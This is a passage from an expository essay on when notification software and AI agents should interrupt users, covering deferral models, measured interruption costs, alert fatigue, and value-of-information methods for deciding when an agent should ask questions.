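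W(t) = (c + f(t)) g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) (−g′(s)) ds

To find the best limit, differentiate. The two terms containing f(t)g′(t) cancel, which leaves

W′(t) = f′(t) g(t) + c g′(t).

Dividing by g(t) makes this easier to interpret. Let λ(t) = −g′(t)/g(t), the rate at which a user who is still busy at time t becomes free. Then W falls as long as f′(t) is less than c × λ(t), and the software should keep waiting while this holds. Waiting one more minute adds a loss of f′(t) but gives a chance λ(t) of avoiding the interruption cost c.

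The best policy is always to interrupt now, to wait until some time t at which W reaches a minimum, or to wait until the user is free, however long that takes. (At one point the paper states the test for a minimum the wrong way round, but it later applies the correct one.)

### Constant loss

Take the simplest assumptions, a constant loss rate r and an exponential waiting time. Under the second assumption, a busy user is equally likely to become free in any given minute, no matter how long she has been busy. The rate λ is then constant, and the average wait until she is free is 1/λ. The total cost becomes

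W(t) = r/λ + (c − r/λ) e^(−λt).

At t = 0 this equals c, the loss from interrupting her immediately. As t grows, it moves without reversing towards r/λ, the loss expected before she is free, so no intermediate limit can be best. The software should interrupt at once if r/λ is greater than c, and otherwise wait until she is free.

With the manager's figures, c is $3.50 and r is $2.80 an hour. If she is typically free within half an hour, the expected loss from waiting is $1.40, so the software should wait. If she typically takes two hours, the expected loss is $5.60, so the software should interrupt now. The break-even point is an average wait of 1.25 hours.

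### Deadlines

A limit becomes useful when the loss is uneven. Suppose a message reaches the manager's computer at 11:00 saying that a supplier's van leaves at noon, and that missing it will cost $30. Learning this at 11:50 is as good as learning it at 11:00. Her waiting time is exponential with an average of 30 minutes, so there is a 13.5% chance that she will still be busy at noon. The expected costs are:

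- Interrupting at 11:00: $3.50.
- Waiting until she is free, with no limit: 0.135 × $30 = $4.06.
- Waiting until just before noon and then interrupting: 0.135 × $3.50 = $0.47.

Software that could only interrupt now or wait for a free moment would interrupt the manager at 11:00. If it can instead wait for a free moment up to a limit just before noon, and interrupt her then if none has come, it avoids most of the interruptions and never misses the van. If she needs ten minutes to arrange the collection, the limit has to move to 11:50, which raises the expected cost to about $0.66, still far less than the cost of interrupting her at 11:00.

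Many losses come on less suddenly. Achlioptas and Horvitz keep the exponential waiting time and analyse a loss that rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. The loss rate f′ climbs to a peak and falls again, so it equals λc at most twice. The earlier time comes just before the loss gets steep, and it is the only intermediate limit worth considering. The software compares this limit with waiting until the user is free and picks the option with the lower expected loss.

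However, their algorithm makes the software wait until the user is free whenever f′ equals λc fewer than two times, which can be a mistake if the news is most urgent when it arrives. Suppose the loss approaches $20 exponentially, reaching 63% of that after 15 minutes. The loss rate starts well above λc and equals it only once as it falls. If the manager's average wait is 30 minutes, waiting until she is free costs about $13.30, while interrupting her at once costs $3.50. Software can avoid this error by also calculating the cost of interrupting now.

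### Forty-three seconds

Whether deferral works in practice depends on how long people stay busy. The main evidence comes from 113 Microsoft employees, mostly program managers, developers and testers, who used a telephone system that had to determine when to put calls through. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, a companion paper by Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani from the same year, explains that the employees wrote their own rules for when they counted as busy, based on which programs they were using and whether a microphone picked up a conversation nearby. Over three working days, between 10:00 and 16:00, the researchers logged 4,803 busy periods. These lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two.

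The companion paper calls these durations an upper bound on how long a message would wait, since a message may arrive in the middle of a busy period. This is true of each period but not of the averages, because long periods take up more time and a message arriving at random is more likely to land in one. The average wait is the mean of the squared durations divided by twice the mean duration. Here that is about 53 seconds, which is longer than the average busy period.

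Even so, at a loss rate of $2.80 an hour, waiting 53 seconds costs the manager about four cents, against $3.50 for interrupting her. Interrupting at once would be cheaper than waiting until she was free only if the loss rate exceeded about $240 an hour.

Some people stay busy much longer than others. In an earlier study, two employees watched five hours of video of their own office work and marked how costly an interruption would have been at each moment. The program manager's high-cost periods averaged 21 seconds, while the software developer's averaged 202 seconds.

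The companion paper also replayed a week of e-mail for two employees against the log of when they were busy. Deferring alerts for up to four minutes would have cut the number that reached them at busy times from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other. No alerts were actually deferred, so the replay couldn't show whether they would have been less annoying or whether either employee would have minded the delay.

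### Users who have left an agent running

These figures cover only people who were active at their desks, so they leave out anyone who was at lunch or in a meeting elsewhere. A busy period could also end without the person finishing anything. If the manager's rule classed her as busy whenever a spreadsheet was the active window, she would become "free" as soon as she switched windows to look up a number. That may not be a good moment to interrupt her, so other researchers have looked for natural breaks between tasks.

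When a user has left an agent running, the time until she is free can be very different from the time to discovery. The manager may have a free moment every minute while she works on the budget and still not look at the agent until 15:00. If the agent can put a message on her screen wherever she is working, it can wait for one of those moments, since a minute's delay does almost no harm. If its messages appear only in its own window, she won't see them until she goes back to it.

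Recent studies of agent users suggest that this can take a while. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Eleven said they switched to other work while an agent ran, and they often stayed on it longer than they had intended. They found it hard to plan around runs of unpredictable length. One said a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", and reported missing the end of runs "all the time", even when watching for it.

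Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, found a similar pattern among 19 experienced developers. Sheridan's classic account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots has a stage called "monitor". The developers described a separate stage, named "wait" in the paper, in which they left the agent alone and did something else. One planned the next task. Another did other work or watched YouTube. Many alternated between reading the agent's output and turning away from it.

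In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. These developers may discover a mistake within seconds. Runs are also often short. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes runs of 15 to 25 minutes as relatively long.

Usage logs from a deployed coding agent give a better idea of the spread. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses 35,037 sessions over 24 hours. In the median session, the agent was working for only 20% of the time the session was open. Most gaps lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. The gaps are only a rough guide to how long users stay away, because they also include waiting for tools and other agents. But a typical gap was longer than the average busy period in the Microsoft data, and the longest gaps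 were hundreds of times longer.

At $2.80 an hour, a ten-minute gap costs $0.47, which rarely justifies an alert, while a 14-hour overnight gap costs $39.20. An agent that used the average gap for everyone would send too many alerts to people who were about to return and too few to people who had gone home.

The mixture of short and long absences also undermines the rule for constant losses. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the manager is busy with something brief, averaging one minute, and a 20% chance that she is absorbed in the budget, averaging three hours. The agent can't tell which. With c at $3.50, the expected costs are:

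- Interrupting now: $3.50.
- Waiting until she is free: $1.72.
- Waiting five minutes and then interrupting: $0.78.

A five-minute limit is best even though the loss rate is constant and there is no deadline. The longer she stays busy, the more likely it is that she is working on the budget and won't be free soon. After five minutes she is almost certainly working on it, and waiting for her to finish would cost $8.40 on average. Achlioptas and Horvitz said they were working on policies that account for how long the user has already been busy. That version of the model is probably more useful for people who leave agents running.

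## What interruptions cost people

The $3.50 cost of interrupting the manager was made up, but much of the advice about when to alert her depended on it. If a message loses $2.80 in value each hour it goes unread, a cost of $3.50 justifies interrupting her only if she wouldn't otherwise check her messages for at least 75 minutes. At 35 cents, the threshold would be seven and a half minutes. Researchers have tried to measure the real cost by asking people how much they mind being interrupted, and by interrupting them and measuring the effect on their work. The two methods can give very different results.

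### What people say they would pay

Horvitz's group at Microsoft asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid a particular disruption while in a particular state of attention. Decision analysts had long used the same kind of question in medicine, and *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) reports that computer users were comfortable answering it. In one example, the user would pay most to avoid a telephone call, followed by a pager, a large desktop alert with a chime, a small alert with a chime, a large silent alert and a small silent one. The chime evidently mattered more than the size of the alert.

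These are prices people said they would pay, and they might actually pay different amounts. Horvitz and colleagues write that the Notification Platform also gave users default costs, which they could change with sliders. As with LookOut, the designers in effect chose the costs for anyone who kept the defaults.

Horvitz and Apacible built the Interruption Workbench, a tool people use to rate the cost of interruptions after the event. A camera films over the subject's shoulder while software logs activity on the computer, in the calendar and in the room. The subject later watches the film and marks whether the cost of being interrupted was high, medium or low during each stretch. They also put a dollar value on each level for each kind of interruption. The software cuts the log into two-second slices and learns to predict the subject's rating from the logged events.

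Two subjects each supplied five hours of data. For the first, the model picked the right level 73% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common level. For the second, it scored 64%, compared with 37%. Most of this accuracy came from data on computer activity. Without the camera, microphone and calendar, the models still scored 64% for the first subject and 60% for the second.

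These scores probably overstate how well the models perform. Horvitz and Apacible drew the test slices at random from the same sessions as the training slices, and the first subject changed level only 202 times in 9,384 slices. A typical test slice therefore had nearly identical neighbours in the training data. Training on some days and testing on others would have been a harder test and closer to how people would use the software.

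The models also worked badly on other people. The first subject's model was 28% accurate on the second subject, and the second subject's model was 32% accurate on the first. Always guessing the most common level would have beaten both. A model trained on three people did better, at 55% and 66%, but its training data included recordings of the two people it was tested on.

Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani report that a program manager and a software developer rated videos of their own work and marked 20% and 29% of it, respectively, as high cost to interrupt. An alert sent at random would usually have missed these moments, which limits the benefit of better timing.

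### Asking at random moments

Filming people and having them rate the film takes hours. BusyBody, a later Microsoft program, instead asked users on the spot whether they were busy. It occasionally played a harp sound and showed a small window with two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". Users could limit the number of questions per hour. The program built a model for each user from their answers and a log of their activity.

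Horvitz, Koch and Apacible (2004) tested *BusyBody* on four colleagues over several weeks. The system predicted two participants' answers about whether they were busy with 87% and 85% accuracy, after 2,365 and 1,449 training cases. For the other two, who supplied 789 and 470 cases, accuracy was 70% and 71%. The paper does not report how often each person was busy, so 87% could be a large or small improvement on guessing. One participant put the cost of an interruption at a dollar when busy and nothing when free.

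James Fogarty, Scott Hudson and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recorded 602 hours of sound and video in the offices of four senior university administrators. About twice an hour, a recorded voice asked the administrators to rate how interruptible they were, from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible). They gave 672 ratings, 32% of which were fives.

Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues then compared a statistical model with human judgement in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005). They paid 40 people, mostly students, to watch clips and guess the administrators' ratings. The observers told fives from lower ratings 76.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the model and 68% for always guessing "not a five". But the model's inputs came from people who had gone through the recordings and noted who was talking, typing or standing up, not from real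 sensors.

In *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (2004), Fogarty, Hudson and Lai installed microphones, motion detectors, and switches on doors and telephones in the offices of ten employees of a corporate research laboratory. Their model correctly predicted 79.5% of 975 interruptibility ratings, compared with 70.1% for always guessing the same rating. A separate model for the two managers was right for 87.7% of their ratings.

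Both studies found that talking was a strong sign of a bad moment to interrupt. In the first, knowing only whether anyone was talking gave 75.9% accuracy. In the second, the most useful single clue was whether the telephone had been off the hook. This result is partly due to how the researchers scored unanswered prompts. In the first study, they recorded a five when an administrator heard the prompt and didn't answer. These 54 cases made up a quarter of all the fives, and nearly all involved someone who was on the telephone or with a visitor. In the later study, they also recorded a five when a subject on the telephone didn't answer.

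Overall accuracy also hides the errors that matter most to someone who doesn't want to be disturbed. The ten employees rated 292 moments a five, the worst for an interruption, and the model identified only 135 of them, fewer than half.

Suppose an alert costs the manager $4 at a moment she would rate as five and $0.50 at any other. If her days resemble those of the ten employees, an alert at a random moment costs $1.55 on average. If the software holds alerts whenever the model predicts a five, the alerts it sends cost $1.19 on average. A perfect model would reduce this to $0.50, so the sensor-based model achieves about a third of the possible saving, not counting any loss from delaying alerts.

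People differed so much that a default cost would have been wrong for many of them. One researcher in the laboratory chose the most interruptible rating in 67 of 105 answers, while another never chose it in 68. A personal model avoids this problem, but its user has to answer the prompts used to build it. BusyBody's users found its questions "somewhat annoying", and one of the ten employees asked Fogarty's team to take the equipment away because the prompts were annoying.

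### Interrupting between tasks

A rating describes how someone feels about a moment, which may differ from how an interruption at that moment affects their work. Experimenters can measure that effect by giving everyone the same interruption and changing only when it arrives. Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan did this with 50 people in *On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems* (2006). Participants worked on a series of computer tasks, and small extra tasks appeared either during a main task or between main tasks.

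The total amount of work was the same, but when the extra tasks arrived in the middle of a main task rather than after it, people took 3% to 27% longer over the main tasks and made twice as many errors. They were also 31% to 106% more annoyed, and their anxiety rose twice as much. Waiting a few seconds for the end of a task was often enough to avoid these effects.

Shamsi Iqbal and Bailey applied the finding in software, which they described in their 2008 paper *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks*. The software detected breakpoints, the moments when one piece of work ends and another begins, and held notifications until the next one. People were less frustrated and responded faster than when notifications arrived immediately. They preferred to get notifications relevant to their current work at smaller breakpoints, while other notifications could wait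 for larger ones.

The advantage of interrupting at breakpoints is probably the best-supported result in this research. Several experiments with different tasks have found it, though many came from Bailey's group and used short laboratory tasks. A breakpoint is also a better sign than a window switch that the manager is free. By Iqbal and Bailey's standard, she would be free when she finished a section of the budget.

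Choosing when to interrupt involves more than finding breakpoints. Daniel McFarlane compared four ways of coordinating interruptions, including delivering them immediately and letting the user decide when to take them. Fogarty and colleagues note that none of the four was best on every measure of performance. They also cite experiments by Mary Czerwinski, Ed Cutrell and Horvitz in which an instant message disrupted people's work even when they ignored it, so an alert could disrupt the manager even if the manager decides not to read it.

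### Speed, stress and recovery

One well-known experiment appears to contradict the finding that interruptions slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke had 48 people answer a set of office e-mails. Some worked undisturbed, while others had to deal with questions by telephone and instant message. The interrupted group finished the e-mails in less time and the quality was no worse, but they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

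Bailey and Konstan compared a badly timed interruption with a well-timed one, whereas Mark and her colleagues compared interruptions with none. People who expect to be interrupted may hurry, but those in Mark's experiment only had to keep this up for about 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could do so all day.

If c counts only minutes spent on the main task, Mark's result makes it negative, and an agent using that number would interrupt the manager to speed her up. If c is measured in dollars or utility, it can include stress, but then someone has to decide how many minutes of work a given amount of stress is worth.

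Outside the laboratory, interruptions can take much more time. Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees over two weeks for *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, published in 2007. After an alert drew them away, participants spent an average of nearly 10 minutes on the diversion. They then took another 10 to 15 minutes to return to focused work on the interrupted task.

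*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites similar or longer recovery times for programmers. In a 2024 study by Meyer and colleagues, programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption when fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture and security.

Some of those 10 to 15 minutes went on useful work, because someone who leaves a report to answer an e-mail may stay in the inbox to answer other messages that need a reply. A log records when people came back to the report, but not when they would have taken a break anyway.

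Even so, recovery times suggest a much higher c than the prices people state. Suppose the manager's time is worth $60 an hour. If an alert takes 10 minutes of her time, c is $10, ten times what BusyBody's participant said an interruption cost when busy. With a loss rate of $2.80 an hour, the agent should alert her if she won't look for more than about 21 minutes when c is $1, or about three and a half hours when c is $10. She plans to look at 15:00, four hours after the mistake, so an alert at 11:00 is worth sending at either value. If the alert takes 15 minutes of her time, c is $15 and the alert is no longer worth sending.

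Nobody has shown whether stated prices or recovery times are the right figure to use. People could easily fail to notice their slow return to work, so the prices they state may leave it out, while recovery times may include time spent on things they wanted to do. The choice hardly matters for an urgent message, but it determines what happens to the many messages with moderate loss rates.

People also interrupt themselves. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks, which found that self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones. Even if an agent stays silent, its user may still be disrupted if she keeps stopping work to check its progress.

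### Assistants that wait for a pause

Programming tools let researchers test the timing of interruptions in everyday work. A code-completion assistant can offer a suggestion after every keystroke, which the developer accepts, rejects or ignores. A badly timed suggestion is far less disruptive than an unwanted telephone call, but it may happen hundreds of times a day.

*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) tested three ways of timing a coding assistant's suggestions over two months with nine developers at a Russian university. In the first phase, the assistant made suggestions without delay. In the second, it waited for a fixed pause in typing, between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds depending on the day. In the third, it adjusted the pause every minute, shortening it when the developer had been accepting suggestions and lengthening it when they hadn't. It also waited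 a little longer when it classified the developer as debugging rather than writing new code.

| Setting | Suggestions | Accepted | Rejections made within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| Adjusted delay | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.36% |

The last column gives the share of rejections that came too fast for anyone to have read the suggestion. Most of the improvement came from waiting about a second. The adjusted delay added 3.2 percentage points to acceptance, which is weak evidence for the more complicated method. All the developers went through the settings in the same order, so they may also have become better at using the tool. The significance test treats each suggestion as independent, although all the data came from nine developers.

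A higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that developers got more help. An assistant that offers suggestions only after a pause misses any moment when the developer would have welcomed one while typing. Al Awad and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance is a stand-in for productivity, because people may accept code and then rewrite it.

According to Bui and Evangelopoulos, a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues with 65 participants made a similar comparison using an assistant that takes the initiative with larger offers of help. The version that considered what the programmer was doing reached 90% preference, while the version that made offers persistently reached 47%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't come from a single vote between the two. The result fits the older evidence on breakpoints, though people's preferences don't show how much work they got done.

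*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how the timing of help affected people's performance. In the study, 32 people answered difficult factual questions, such as how a turbocharger works, while sensors recorded their mouse movements and changes in their skin's electrical conductance. A model used these signals to estimate when someone was struggling, and a language model then offered an explanation. Each participant also used versions that offered help at random or at deliberately wrong moments. With well-timed help, the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 62%, and the share of moments when people needed help but didn't get it fell from 50.9% to 22.9%.

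This experiment tests the timing of messages about the user's current task. An explanation of turbochargers is most useful while someone is stuck on the question about them, so the best moment to help may also be when they are concentrating hardest. But news about a deleted table has nothing to do with the manager's budget, so if she is having difficulty with the budget, that is a reason to wait.

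Commercial coding agents seem to make little use of any of this. Bui and Evangelopoulos reviewed public documentation for five of them and found no evidence that any calculated the cost of interrupting its user or treated silence as an option. Some may do so without their companies disclosing it.

### Users who are already waiting

Pu and colleagues suggest in their study of short waits that an interruption might disrupt very little if the user is only waiting for the agent. Most of their interviewees, however, switched to other work while they waited, and seven of the 12 also turned to their phones or social media, so an alert would interrupt whatever they had moved on to. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch its errors, and most found its record of its own reasoning hard to follow.

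The interviewees wanted something to do during the wait, but they didn't want it to pop up. One expected to react with "don't tell me what to do." Pu and colleagues therefore built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's own window. It lists ideas the user might want to explore and decisions the agent has made without being asked. The user can ignore the panel.

A quiet panel avoids breaking someone's concentration, but it still takes effort to read. Sixteen people tried tasks with and without the panel. With it, they spent less time on other things, felt less scattered and noticed instructions they had forgotten to give. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions that looked too many steps ahead were the most tiring.

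### When alerts repeat

These studies all measure the harm from each interruption separately. An agent that runs all day may interrupt its manager dozens of times, and how the manager responds to later interruptions depends on what the earlier ones were like.

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's ordering software may warn of an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. A 2020 review of 23 studies by Poly and colleagues found a range of 46% to 96%.

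Doctors often have good reason to override a warning, so a high override rate doesn't show that they are careless. In the 2020 review, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, depending on the study. For example, a doctor who has already checked a patient's kidney function is right to dismiss a warning about it. But dismissing warnings can become routine, and the doctor may then dismiss one that matters.

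Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in 2017 to test two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. Clinicians may grow numb to an alert they have seen many times, or they may be unable to pick out the useful alerts when there are too many. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept one, and repeats for the same patient lowered acceptance further. But when the clinic introduced new alerts, clinicians did not become less responsive to them over time. This supports the second explanation. If it is right, removing repeats should help more than redesigning the alerts to look fresh.

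People respond less often to alarms that are frequently false. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, people worked on a task while alarms sounded, some of them false. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, a behaviour called probability matching. If an alarm was right a quarter of the time, they answered it roughly a quarter of the time.

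It weakens the case for telling the manager about the orders table at 11:00, which came to −9 minutes against −24 for waiting. Now suppose she has had many such alerts, four in five of them needless, and reads only one in five. Say that an alert she ignores still costs her a minute of attention, so that ignoring it comes to −25. The expected value of sending it is then

0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × (−25) = −21.8 minutes.

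Sending the alert is still better than waiting, but only by about two minutes. The agent can recover some of the lost value by putting the important fact in the first few words. Unlike a laboratory alarm, which only makes a noise, "I deleted the orders table" gives the manager a reason to keep reading.

### Warnings about AI errors

Users of AI chatbots repeatedly see a line under the answers warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so the warning gave most of them no new information.

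Respondents also marked the parts of sample messages that they liked or disliked. The ratio of likes to dislikes was about 1.5 to one for "AI can make mistakes" and four to one for "Verify the results". Many wanted more detail, such as how to check an answer or which topics the AI gets wrong most often.

Kelley and colleagues advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings. The survey supports the advice about vagueness in that respondents preferred less vague wording, but it didn't measure whether that wording made people check more. It also didn't test repetition, since nobody saw the same warning day after day. A few respondents said they had checked AI answers at first but stopped as they came to trust them. If people did the same with an agent, its mistakes would take longer to discover.

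### Why a constant cost gives wrong advice

The net-value formula subtracts the same c from every alert sent at an equally good or bad moment. If alerts affect one another, it needs another term. Let d be the expected loss that an alert causes by making the user less likely to notice later ones. The software should then send an alert only if

r × expected time to discovery − c − d

is positive.

Even a small d can change whether an alert is worth sending. Suppose the agent has ten minor things to report during the day, and each alert has a net value of $0.10 by the old formula. Each one also makes the manager two percentage points less likely to read a serious alert that evening. Serious alerts come on one day in ten, and reading one saves her $100. Then d is 0.02 × 0.1 × $100, or $0.20, and the true value of each minor alert is −$0.10. By the old formula, the agent should send all ten for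 a total gain of $1, but sending them would lose her $1.

Software that considers each alert separately can't account for this loss, because it affects a message that doesn't exist yet. Measuring c more accurately wouldn't help. Even if BusyBody predicted perfectly whether the manager was busy, it could still recommend all ten alerts, provided each came at a good moment.

The extra term can also be negative. If an alert is worth reading, the manager may pay more attention to the next one, and the old formula then puts the first alert's value too low. The value of d therefore depends on how often the agent's earlier alerts were useful. The agent can record this, although it can't easily count the alerts she read and silently judged a waste of time.

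The value of c also changes over time. It may be small for a second alert one minute after the first, because the manager has already stopped working on the budget. If the second alert comes an hour later, when she has just found her place again, c may be larger than it was for the first. The clinical and laboratory studies show the direction of these effects, but none gives a value of d for someone supervising an AI agent. A designer can still act on the direction. The same message about the orders table is worth more from an agent that has been quiet all morning than from one that has announced every merged column.

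## What the user's answer is worth

A question interrupts the manager just as an alert does, but its benefit comes from her reply. In LookOut, Horvitz had to set that benefit by hand when he chose a utility for asking. Decision theorists could already calculate it as the value of information, which is how much better someone can expect to do by learning a fact before deciding than by deciding without it.

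In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard worked out what a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid. The knowledge is worth money only because the company would change its own bid. Raiffa and Schlaifer had already applied similar reasoning in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) to businesses deciding whether to pay for a sample of data. A sample usually reduces uncertainty without removing it, and many users' answers do the same.

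Let V(b) be the expected utility of the agent's best action given its present beliefs, b. Suppose it could ask a question q, that the user would give the answer y with probability p(y), and that this answer would change the agent's beliefs to b_y. Then

value of q = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent should ask if the value is greater than c, the cost of interrupting the user. If every answer would lead to the same action, the value is zero.

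### The same doubt with different stakes

Suppose the manager's database has two columns of customer addresses, and she has told the agent to keep the current one. The agent is 70% sure which one that is. A right guess saves her 10 minutes. A wrong guess costs her 20, because parcels go to old addresses. Answering a question takes her 2 minutes. (These figures are invented too.)

- Guessing: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 minute.
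- Acting on her answer: 10 minutes.

The answer is worth 9 minutes, so asking gains her 7 after the cost of the question.

The agent then finds two columns of delivery notes and is again 70% sure which one to keep. This time the notes are almost identical, so a wrong guess still saves her 9 minutes. Guessing saves her 9.7 minutes on average and acting on her answer saves 10, so the answer is worth only 0.3 minutes and the agent should guess.

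As with the scratch table and the orders table, no single confidence threshold suits both cases. At 80% the agent would ask about both, and at 60% it would guess at both. With two options and a reliable answer, the value of asking is the probability of a wrong guess times the difference between a right guess and a wrong one. Asking therefore pays when the agent's confidence is below

1 − c / (value if right − value if wrong).

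For the addresses, that is 1 − 2/30, or about 93%. For the notes, the difference of one minute is less than the time lost by asking, so asking isn't worthwhile at any level of confidence.

The formula changes if guessing is so risky that the agent would do better to leave both columns alone. If a wrong guess about the addresses wasted 40 minutes, guessing would have an expected value of −5 minutes, and leaving them alone would have a value of zero. The answer would then be worth 10 minutes, rather than the 15 it is worth compared with guessing, because its value should be measured against the best the agent could do without asking.

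The manager may also be wrong. If she names the current address column nine times out of ten, acting on her answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 minutes. Her answer is then worth 6 minutes instead of 9, which still justifies asking her.

Recent assistants still use thresholds that ignore the stakes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, built a small program that watches a user's activity and calls a language model when the probability that the user wants help reaches 50%. The program takes about 11 milliseconds per event and improved the suggestions of all 14 language models they tried. But it applies the same threshold to every kind of help, and by Horvitz's formula, 50% is right only if unwanted help does exactly as much harm as wanted help does good.

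### Getting the numbers from a language model

To use the formula, an agent needs probabilities for what the user wants and for how she would answer. Dong and colleagues get both from the language model itself, in a loop:

1. The model takes a list of things that might be true, such as 15 diseases a patient might have, and gives each one a probability.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "Do you have any nausea or vomiting?"
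3. For each disease on the list, it predicts how a patient with that disease would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
4. It adds a question and an imagined answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities of the diseases again. It repeats this for every question and answer.
5. The program works out the expected utility of the best action after each imagined answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts the utility of acting now and the cost of a question.
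6. If the best question has a positive result, the agent asks it and returns to step 1 with the real answer. Otherwise it commits to the action that currently looks best.

With five yes-or-no questions to consider, step 4 requires ten new sets of probabilities before the agent asks anything.

Dong and colleagues tested this on four tasks: guessing an animal from a list of 100, diagnosing a disease from real doctor-patient conversations, predicting which of three flights someone would choose after seeing five of their earlier choices, and buying a product for a shopper whose request left out details. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. They compared their method with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop asking, or asked until their stated confidence reached a threshold.

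A published pair of conversations shows how the stakes affect when the method stops asking questions. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though the model's confidence was 55%. With a 90% confidence threshold, it would have continued until question 17. In the medical task, the model reached 90% confidence in the wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome, after nine questions. The method continued to question 13 and ended with a diagnosis of constipation.

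Over all the tasks, two models and several costs per question, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points of utility. The largest gain comes from a series of tests in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, played the animal and medical games at five different costs per question:

| Cost per question | Best tuned rival | Value of information |
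|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues describe the 1.36 gain as coming from a high-cost setting, but it occurs at the middle cost, and the method lost at both higher costs. At 0.20, the best policy was never to ask. An agent with accurate probabilities can't do worse on average than never asking, because it asks only when it expects to gain. Unless the sample was unlucky, the model must have overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

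Some of the results described as "matched" were narrow losses for the method. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14 on the two games, well above the best threshold's 11.49 but just below the 14.40 that the model got by asking up to 20 questions every time. The comparison favored the rivals, though, because the researchers picked the rivals' best setting for each cost after seeing the results. The flight task is better evidence for the method, because GPT-4.1 asked 1.5 questions on average and did as well as when it always asked four.

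As with LookOut, someone has to supply the utilities and the cost of a question. The method also depends heavily on well-calibrated probabilities. Suppose the database agent is 95% sure about the address columns but is right only 70% of the time. It would value the manager's answer at 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes, which is less than the cost of asking, so it would guess. On average, she would lose the 7 minutes she could have gained if it had asked.

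### Rationing questions

A designer who doubts the agent's estimates can limit how often it asks. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave agents an interruption budget, a cap on the number of optional questions in one task. Once an agent reaches the cap, the software refuses further optional questions and tells the agent to proceed with what it knows, using sensible defaults.

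The cap doesn't count exchanges that the organisation's policy requires, such as checking a customer's identity or getting a compulsory confirmation. Otherwise, an agent that had reached the cap would have to break the policy or abandon the task. Suppose the manager's company requires her approval before an agent deletes any live table. The agent could always ask for that approval, but if it added "And shall I rename the others?", the whole message would count as optional. A question about how to repair a mistake would also count as optional unless a policy required it.

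Another language model classifies messages as optional or not. On 100 test messages, it agreed with two human annotators 91% of the time on average, and the annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time.

Compulsory questions still take up the user's attention. In Zhang and colleagues' customer-service tests, agents without a budget sent an average of 2.8 optional and 3.4 compulsory requests per conversation. A budget of one question reduced the measured demand on the user's attention by 73%, but by only 38% when the researchers counted each compulsory request as one unit. Neither figure includes messages that inform the user without requesting anything, so an agent could announce every merged column and stay within its budget.

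### Charging for bad questions

Counting questions treats a good one and a pointless one alike. Zhang and colleagues therefore add two surcharges. A language model acting as judge rates how readable each message is, r, from 0 to 20, and how valuable the question is, v, from 0 to 10. The cost of the message is then

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10),

which lies between 1 and 3. A question gets a high value only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it.

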